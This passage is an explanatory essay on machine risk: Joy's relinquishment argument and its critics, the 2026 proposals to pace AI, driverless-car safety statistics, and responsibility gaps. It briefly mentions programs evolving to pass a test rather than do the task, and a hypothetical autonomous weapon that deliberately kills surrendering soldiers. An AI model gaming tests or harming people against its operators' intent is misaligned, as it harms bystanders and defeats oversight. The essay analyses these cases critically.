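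His closing dilemma doesn't help him either. Many philosophers hold that human choices have physical causes without thinking that the will is an illusion. Wiener's argument about speed and goals also works whether or not the will is an illusion.

Two decades later the mathematician P. R. Masani asked for comments on an older paper of Wiener's, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". In his draft comments, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified, and he called it a disservice to science to blame the computer "for man's failings". He preferred the older paper, where Wiener had written that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in any independent will. Samuel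 thought that conclusion was still valid.

Wiener and Samuel agreed about where the trouble comes from. They disagreed about how much harm machines could do by carrying out human mistakes at speed, a question Samuel hardly addressed in his refutation. He also admitted in the drafts that recent progress in computer chips would have alarmed Wiener much more.

### Joy's premises and the replies to them

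Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when *Wired* magazine published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in April 2000. Joy (2000) traces his alarm to a hotel bar in 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was predicting that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions "criminally insane" but found some merit in the passage. The danger it describes resembles the one Wiener saw in clever slaves, but it does not depend on the machines wanting anything.

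Joy's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves.
2. Using these technologies destructively will take knowledge, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons needed.
3. A few people, or a single laboratory accident, could therefore do harm on an enormous scale.
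4. The technologies will arrive within decades, because companies expect to make a great deal of money from them.
5. No defence will be adequate in time.
6. People should therefore give up the most dangerous ones.

Joy's argument depends mostly on self-replication. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". If a machine and all its descendants each made one copy an hour, there would be more than 16 million of them after a day. Nanotechnologists call the extreme case gray goo. The engineer Eric Drexler had described artificial "bacteria" that could out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

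That calculation assumes unlimited resources. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) answer that replication always depends on an environment. They compare Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000 (eight doublings) while food production would grow only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. They also cite the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled surroundings and that designers were nowhere near matching the adaptability that living things had evolved.

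This reply is strong for robots and nanobots, which would need power and a supply of parts that are hard to make. It is much weaker for engineered germs, because they already have the adaptability that Merkle's machines lack, and they live in people. Brown and Duguid note that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own hosts, and that people can organise against it. Both points make extinction less likely, but a germ could still kill a great many people before it died out or was stopped.

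In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) used computer viruses as a test case. They replicate, and people had feared they would destroy the networks they infected, but defences had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. Joy could reply that such viruses are seldom deadly. Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case, since people would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat. But network defenders learned by suffering thousands of attacks and patching the holes. Joy's point about gray goo was that there are some accidents "we cannot afford" even once, and experience with survivable attacks doesn't show that anyone would handle the first deadly one correctly.

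Kurzweil agreed with Joy that knowledge alone would soon be enough to cause mass destruction. He said he often defended Joy against sceptics, and he expected that routine biotechnology laboratories would be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. However, this part of the argument covers both misuse, such as a terrorist releasing a plague, and Wiener's concern, unintended behaviour, such as a replicator escaping from a laboratory whose staff meant no harm. Joy moves between the two with little warning, and his strongest evidence, that destructive knowledge is easy to obtain, mostly concerns misuse.

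The robotics part of Joy's argument is the weakest. He expected enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030, and thought it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people facing superior robots to the South American marsupials that died out when northern mammals crossed the isthmus of Panama. But computing power is not intelligence, and Joy half admitted this when he said he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. An intelligent robot would also still need mines, chip plants and motor factories to reproduce. Brown and Duguid report that experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

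Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, also rejected Joy's argument about robots and thought we should instead fear what some people may do with them. The *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* criticises Bringsjord for taking up Joy's concerns only to rebut them, and describes him as very sceptical that intelligent machines are possible. His warning about people doesn't depend on that scepticism. It applies well to misuse but poorly to the Cruise crash, where nobody was trying to hurt anyone.

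Joy also had to argue that defences would fail, because otherwise the sensible response would be to build them. He cited the Reagan administration's missile-defence plan as a shield that could not work. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. Kurzweil and other critics still put their hopes in defences. Neither side had much evidence, since nobody could test defences against weapons that didn't exist.

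### Relinquishment

Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic option left if shields fail. People would "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning behind that decision was close to his own: the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed.

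The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Joy's nuclear example is also discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations to put nuclear work under international control, but the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

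Joy knew that compliance would be hard to check, and argued that it would be harder the more forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a comparatively easy case, because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. A laboratory that engineers a virus to cure a disease, however, looks much like one that engineers a virus to cause it. He therefore wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, with new protection for trade secrets so that companies would accept it. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

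Kurzweil attacked relinquishment as unworkable. He argued that nanotechnology is just the result of a trend towards smaller parts across all technology, so there is no single project to stop. Giving up whole fields, he said, would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He also called relinquishment "economic suicide" for any company or country that tried it while others carried on.

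He instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator carries no instructions for copying itself and must fetch them from a secure central server, so copying stops if the server stops sending them. This built-in constraint removes a dangerous ability from the machine, so unlike the Cruise taxi's rule, it doesn't depend on the machine recognising a dangerous situation.

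Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Kurzweil wrote that they agreed technology should advance but differed over how much of it to relinquish. Joy wrote of giving up "certain" technologies but never listed them, so his critics could argue as if he had proposed a total halt, and his supporters had nothing definite to defend. The objection that bans drive research underground also applies to Kurzweil's narrower bans, because a terrorist will ignore a guideline too. The main advantage of a narrow ban is that it restricts honest researchers less.

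The philosopher Max More did notice that problem. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accepted fine-grained limits for those willing to follow them and concluded that open societies must develop the technologies faster to defend themselves against those who were not. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little and might avert an infinite loss. By the same reasoning, relinquishment would be a good bet if it greatly cut the risk of extinction and did little harm. More argued that neither condition held. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and expected a partial version to raise the risk by disarming the responsible. He also argued that people would die whom the forgone medicine could have saved.

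The objection that relinquishment would sacrifice benefits is serious, and Joy's essay doesn't deal with it properly. He cites one estimate, from the philosopher John Leslie, that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, but he doesn't try to work out how far relinquishment would reduce that risk or how many cures it would delay. More's remedy is also incomplete. If every open society speeds up because it fears that others will, each gives the others a reason to speed up, and Joy had called such a race perhaps the greatest risk of all.

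Brown and Duguid objected that Joy saw only individuals and their inventions. He had written that the world was moving into the new century with "no brakes", and they replied that society has many, including courts, regulators, professional networks and angry customers. Their main example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, protesters, regulators and shoppers had forced the industry to retreat. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, and the clean-up after it contaminated other crops was costing hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated threats do damage of their own, as when Malthus's calculations helped to justify harsh laws against the poor. But the brakes they described mostly worked after a product was on sale and people had seen something they disliked,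 whereas Wiener had asked what to do when that is too late.

### How the forecasts have fared

Wiener made few dated predictions. Friends of his expected master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years, and they arrived after about 23. In the older paper that Masani sent out, Wiener expected automatic factories to come before machines that could translate or file documents. As Samuel pointed out, the reverse happened, because even menial factory work depends on vision more than anyone had realised.

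Joy thought molecular assemblers, the machines in the gray goo scenario, were quite likely by 2020. None exists, no robot makes copies of itself from raw materials, and no self-replicating machine has caused problems outside a computer. His forecast for computing was much more accurate. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030, and a single specialised AI chip already comes close to that if low-precision arithmetic counts.

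Some of Joy's critics made worse predictions about machine intelligence than he did. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, and joked that language processing was always just around the next corner. Ordinary chatbots have long since exceeded that forecast. Brown and Duguid were right that nanotechnology had no route from simulation to working devices. They were half right about genetically modified crops, since public opposition kept most of these crops out of Europe but farmers elsewhere planted far more than in 2001.

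The intelligent machines built so far don't reproduce, so they are closer to Wiener's picture than to Joy's. Joy's argument about replication has hardly been tested, and the absence of gray goo is little evidence about the risk from engineered germs.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In November Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for a legal limit on how fast AI can improve AI (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build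 powerful AI first. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next, and Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

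Everyone involved means to go on building, so none of this is relinquishment. Amodei's reasons for refusing a pause are largely the ones Kurzweil and More gave in 2000, and the idea of holding back each step until safeguards catch up is close to Wiener's "pari passu". Competition is still the main obstacle. No single lab can slow down alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which is why the July signers wanted governments involved. Joy's verification problem has also returned. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A naive comparison would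 therefore put them closer to the limit than OpenAI's models even if they were no more capable.

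## The argument for constraining machines, premise by premise

Wiener and Joy argued largely from machines that did not exist yet. The case for constraints can also start from robots already in use:

1. Capable robots will sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend.
2. Testing cannot remove this possibility.
3. Some of these acts will seriously harm people who did not consent to the risk.
4. People often cannot step in fast enough to prevent the harm.
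5. Anyone who creates a risk of a foreseeable kind must guard against it, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular act.

Therefore, such machines should operate under limits that hold whatever the cause of the behaviour.

Makers usually respond to an accident by fixing its cause, as Uber did when it changed how its software tracked pedestrians. That prevents the same failure from recurring but does little to prevent others. Making a robot arm's motor too weak to break a bone, by contrast, prevents that injury whether a sensor fails, the goal is badly written or the controller learns a new way to swing. Software limits are less dependable, because a machine that misreads a scene will also misapply its rules, as the Cruise taxi did.

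### Surprises that hurt nobody

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco show that robots do things their makers did not intend. A critic can accept this and still doubt that it calls for limits, since much unintended behaviour is harmless and some is useful. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosophers van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) give the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know what move it will make next, but this is not a moral problem, because it can only play Go. The unintended looping of Watson and Ficici's robots outperformed the textbook design in some conditions.

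This is a good objection to limits on novelty, but the argument is for limits on harm. A robot with a speed cap, for instance, can still drive in loops. AlphaGo is also tightly constrained, since it cannot act outside the game. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, though critics of "moral" robots, draw this lesson themselves and recommend restricting where unpredictable machines may work. They therefore accept a version of the conclusion.

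Confinement has drawbacks, though. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, discuss a later proposal by Robbins to "envelop" AI systems, as a dishwasher encloses the whole job of washing dishes in a box. A humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink might hit somebody. For a driverless car, the box would be a zone with special signs and markings, closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this could make people less safe overall, because human drivers, who may be more dangerous, would still do all the driving elsewhere. An animal or a person could also get into the zone.

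### How far testing can go

A maker might hope to find all the dangerous behaviour before selling the machine. For rare harms, this takes an impractical amount of testing.

Suppose a machine has completed n independent trials without a failure, and has the same unknown probability p of failing in each. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a hundred.

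Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this kind of statistics to cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier, its maker would need about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

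Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that the RAND Corporation, where Kalra and Paddock worked, estimated it would take 5 billion miles if the car were really 20% safer. The paper objects that RAND's model used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 3/n rule doesn't have this problem, because it comes directly from the probability of seeing no failures.

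Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe, and that the industry needed other methods.

Ten years later, there is much more evidence. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

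| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58, a gap far too large to be luck.

The distance is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it was not free of deaths. In 2025 a speeding Tesla ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither event suggests a fault in Waymo's software, but a comparison that ignores fault has to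 count such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. It reviewed hundreds of crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and selected the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

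*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind that announcement, found no fatal crashes in the reports. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period. By the 3/n rule, no deaths over that distance only shows that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. Nothing suggests that the cars were anywhere near that dangerous.

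These results show that a driverless car can be much safer than people, but they don't show that testing has removed unintended behaviour. The 3/n rule assumes that every mile tests the same machine in the same conditions. Waymo pools data across software releases because splitting it up would leave too few miles to analyse, so a new release starts with older software's safety record. The cities in the data also get no appreciable snow, so the figures provide little evidence about driving in it.

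Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars might drive past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms out. It told the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate.

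The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Waymo's fleet has been growing, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if each car now makes the mistake less often. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate because the total number of incidents isn't public. Still, a company with one of the best crash records on the road had to recall its cars over a basic rule that protects children, and the regulator does not yet know whether the fix worked.

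Simulation can cover more situations than driving can. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful but covers only the crashes that somebody chose to reconstruct. A maker that keeps adjusting its software until it passes a fixed set of scenarios may also end up with software that handles little else, much as Ofria's programs evolved to pass his test.

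### Who bears the risk

Unlike someone who orders a robotaxi, the pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco had not agreed to any risk. In October 2026, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a highway in Vallejo, California, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026).

But pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles would have had about 87 more crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 55 more that killed or seriously injured somebody. If a regulator had kept the cars off the road until Waymo could prove they caused fewer deaths, and people had driven those miles instead, bystanders would have been among those hurt. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented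 more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

The objection is strong against limits that keep a machine out of use despite good evidence that it is safer than the people it would replace. It is much weaker against limits on how the machine behaves in use. For example, a rule against driving on after a possible collision would not have taken any Waymos off the road.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A fleet could injure far fewer people overall and still behave badly around school buses or at the scene of a fire. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) accepts that a robotaxi may be safer on an average road in normal conditions, but asks what it will do in unruly ones. Waymo's record also doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. Firms operating driverless cars in the US must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo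 publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other firms' cars crash per mile.

However, limiting a machine's behaviour can also cause deaths. Uber's one-second pause was a precaution, and it delayed the braking in Tempe. A car that stopped for every doubtful object would risk being hit from behind. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore needs to estimate the injuries it would cause as well as those it would prevent.

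### When there is no time to intervene

Wiener worried about the speed of machines, and close human supervision is often a poor remedy for it. IIHS notes that the monotony of watching a partly automated car wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Formosa and Ryan add that emergency braking leaves no time to consult a human.

Many robots, though, are slow or do work that can wait. A robot that delivers hospital linen can stop in front of a closed ward and ask a nurse what to do. The argument for a built-in limit is weaker in such cases, because a person can do the checking.

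This also suggests that some machines could be constrained simply by slowing them down. A robot arm moving at 20 centimetres a second, for example, travels only that far in the second an attendant may need to press the stop button. A car on a fast road can't be constrained this way, since driving at walking pace would create other dangers.

### What makers owe to the people at risk

A quarry owner who sets off an explosive cannot predict where each stone will land, but she knows that stones will fly, so she has to clear people from the area first. Similarly, the maker of a learning robot may be unable to predict the movement that will injure someone, but the maker knows that a heavy moving arm can crush people and that a car can run them over. The duty to take precautions applies before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't depend on settling who deserves blame afterwards.

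Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ordinary product safety already deals with this. Lift doors have sensors so that they don't close on people, lawn mowers have blade guards, and hobs have lights that warn when they are hot. People also avoid using dangerous products in the wrong places, such as chainsaws in daycare centres. Nobody concluded that these products needed their own ethics.

They are largely right about the duty, which is much older than robots. But if product safety already requires makers to guard against foreseeable kinds of harm, the moral premise is true and society has already accepted part of the conclusion. The remaining dispute is whether the usual methods are good enough for robots. A mower's blade is dangerous in the same way five years after it is sold, and one guard prevents most of the harm, whereas a robot's behaviour can change overnight with a software update and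 depends on surroundings the maker never saw. Recalls, the usual remedy for a defective car, have not yet fixed the school-bus problem a year after the update.

Precaution can also seem to have no stopping point. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has argued that the only way to minimise harm is to build morally competent robots, and that almost any everyday situation can become morally charged. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that if leaked personal data counts as harm, the same reasoning would require moral competence in televisions, fridges, alarm clocks and kettles. They are criticising the case for moral reasoning in machines, but the difficulty affects any argument from possible harm. The bound 3/n shrinks with more trials but never reaches zero, so a cautious enough regulator could always ask for more trials.

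However, a duty to guard against a risk doesn't require eliminating it. The quarry owner has to clear the area around the blast, but not the whole county. How much precaution is reasonable depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how many people it could affect and what they would lose by giving up the machine. For a kettle, an automatic cut-off and a well-designed handle are about enough.

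When a robot takes over a job that people do, its safety record can be compared with theirs. A regulator could keep a new machine under tight limits until the evidence shows it is at least as safe as people, then relax them. The evidence shows this for Waymo's cars on injuries, but not yet on deaths. A new system that had driven one million miles without a death would have shown only that its death rate is below 300 per 100 million miles.

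The premises don't establish whether a machine that is only as safe as a person is safe enough. Some would demand a much better safety record before exposing bystanders to a new kind of risk, while others would accept a small improvement at once because of the injuries it prevents. For jobs that no person has done, there is no human record to compare with. The premises therefore support having some limits much more firmly than they support any particular limit.

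### Safe machines or moral machines

Every limit discussed so far could be a safety measure. Whether some robots should also reason about right and wrong is a separate question. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call a robot that does this without human input at the time an "artificial moral agent". They require the reasoning to go beyond safety and security, so the term roughly matches Moor's explicit ethical agent. They examine supporters' reasons for building such machines and reject them all.

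One reason given for constraining machines ethically is that robots will inevitably enter hospitals and other places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that working in a moral situation is different from having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

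Another reason is that complex robots will face situations their engineers could not foresee, so they need moral competence to govern their own actions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. They also note that some supporters of moral machines promise an increase in public trust, but think it is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trusted.

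Van Wynsberghe and Robbins then ask how anyone would tell a good robot from a bad one. If an elderly person asks for a fourth glass of wine, the robot could fetch it and contribute to poor health, or refuse and override the person's choice. In a more serious example, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Some supporters hope that machines will reason about such cases better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this would require a known standard of moral truth, and that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. They conclude that supporters have not made their case, and call for a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills".

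Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. They describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot will not knock you into a river, but it will not try to pull you out either.
- The safety of one person conflicts with that of another, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
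- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot concerned only with safety might try to make sure a patient always takes her medication, even when she has chosen to refuse it.

They want moral agents for these situations when leaving the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. They accept that losing moral skills is a real danger, but think it would be perverse to refuse better decision-makers just so that people can keep making worse decisions themselves. They argue that a car might have time to weigh the moral considerations in a crash, where a human driver acts on instinct.

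Formosa and Ryan show that a robot's design has to respect values other than safety, but it doesn't follow that the robot has to do the moral reasoning. For the patient who refuses her medication, the designers can decide in advance that the robot will accept the refusal and tell a nurse if missing the dose would be dangerous. This rule is an ethical constraint because it protects her freedom to choose, but the robot only has to follow it.

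The same reply applies to one of their examples. They imagine a car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because it is programmed to maximise happiness. They regard this as a very simple moral agent that engineers could probably build today, though they don't say anyone should. But whoever chose to count pedestrians made the moral decision. An engineer could write nearly the same code, call it "injury reduction" and never mention ethics.

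The best-documented crashes did not involve dilemmas of this kind either, since neither vehicle had to choose between two people. The car in Tempe needed to brake earlier, and the taxi in San Francisco needed to stay where it was. Both had misread the scene, so applying a moral theory to it would not have helped.

The best argument for moral reasoning in machines is that some situations are not anticipated by any rule. Formosa and Ryan point out that an ordinary breathalyser lock cannot take the woman's danger into account, whereas a moral agent could at least try. But the car would first have to find out that she was in danger, and a drunk driver who only wanted to get home could tell it the same story. An emergency override that starts the engine and alerts the police might serve her better than either the ordinary lock or a moral agent, though it would also sometimes help the wrong person.

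Rescue may not require much moral theory either. Winfield once wrote that robots could not be ethical, but he had changed his mind by Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). He proposed a robot that predicts the results of its possible next actions and blocks the unsafe ones. He argued that it was surprisingly easy to extend this design so that the robot also looks for the action that minimises harm to a nearby human. He doubted the result would satisfy a moral philosopher, but it would address Formosa and Ryan's complaint that a safe robot does nothing for someone who has fallen into a river.

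The present evidence shows more clearly that robots need ethical limits than that they need to reason about ethics. But that doesn't make the moratorium a good idea. It would cover robots whose makers claim they have ethical skills, so a company could avoid it by selling the same software without the claim. It might also discourage makers from explaining the moral choices in their designs, which buyers and bystanders have good reason to know. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings. If a car's buyer chooses them, the pedestrians the car might hit will have no say.

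## Who is responsible for what nobody intended

When a robot hurts somebody, people want to know who is to blame and who will pay. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame for harm done by a learning machine.

### Control and knowledge

People usually excuse someone who had no control over what happened or no way of knowing it would happen. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is excused for lack of control, and a nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle is excused for lack of knowledge, but only if she could not reasonably have checked. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that with learning machines, everyone involved can lack both control and knowledge.

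The maker of an ordinary machine, he says, transfers control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Some losses are nobody's fault. If a Mars rover drives into a hole in a sandstorm while its operator on Earth waits 20 minutes for each signal, society bears the loss.

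Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself. It stores video images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches, but it still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and that the rover's mistake came from what it had learned on Mars. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO adjusts its own gait and discovers that galloping saves battery power. While galloping round the flat, it hits a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

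Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, so people can find out how it will behave only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can continue after the machine is sold, so its behaviour may change after testing. Such a machine also has to make mistakes to learn, so its makers have to allow some. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of actions, nobody has enough control to deserve blame. Society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

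Whether a maker is responsible depends largely on how much it has to know about what its machine will do. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But people often blame someone who knew only the odds of causing harm. A drunk driver doesn't know that he will hit anyone, and most drunk drivers get home safely, yet he is culpable because he knows the risk. The dog's maker is in a similar position, since it chose to sell a machine that experiments with ways of moving in homes with small children.

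A gap in responsibility remains when the makers took reasonable care and harm happened anyway. The rover in the sandstorm shows that this can happen even when a machine doesn't learn, so learning only adds more cases of the same kind.

### Sparrow's robot war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers blaming the programmer, the commander and the machine, and rejects all three.

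If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. Sparrow also argues that the more a machine learns for itself, the less its choices belong to its programmers. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But parents stop being responsible because their grown children become responsible for themselves, and Sparrow denies that the weapon can be responsible for itself. The owner of a dangerous dog is a closer comparison, because the dog can never take over the owner's responsibility.

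Responsibility also depends on what the programmers knew. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog, there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and a gap is most plausible when they did not know. Many real cases would fall in between, such as when an engineer suspected a problem but didn't test for it. That is negligence or recklessness, and neither requires predicting the particular crime.

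Sparrow accepts that if the weapon is merely unpredictable, the commander is like an officer who orders long-range artillery to fire and is responsible for the deaths when shells land off target. He thinks the comparison fails once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. But he says the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". This is a serious weakness, because his distinction between the weapon and an artillery shell depends on that sense.

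The officer can also be guilty of a lesser wrong than the massacre. Sending out a weapon without checking whether it can recognise a surrender is reckless, even if the officer never wanted prisoners killed. Marcus Schulzke likewise argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility for what such weapons do.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to deserve punishment. When child armies kill civilians, he writes, nobody is responsible. Yet the International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, for recruiting children and using them to fight. He was not charged with particular killings, but few would say that a commander who sends armed children into a village bears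 no blame for what they do there.

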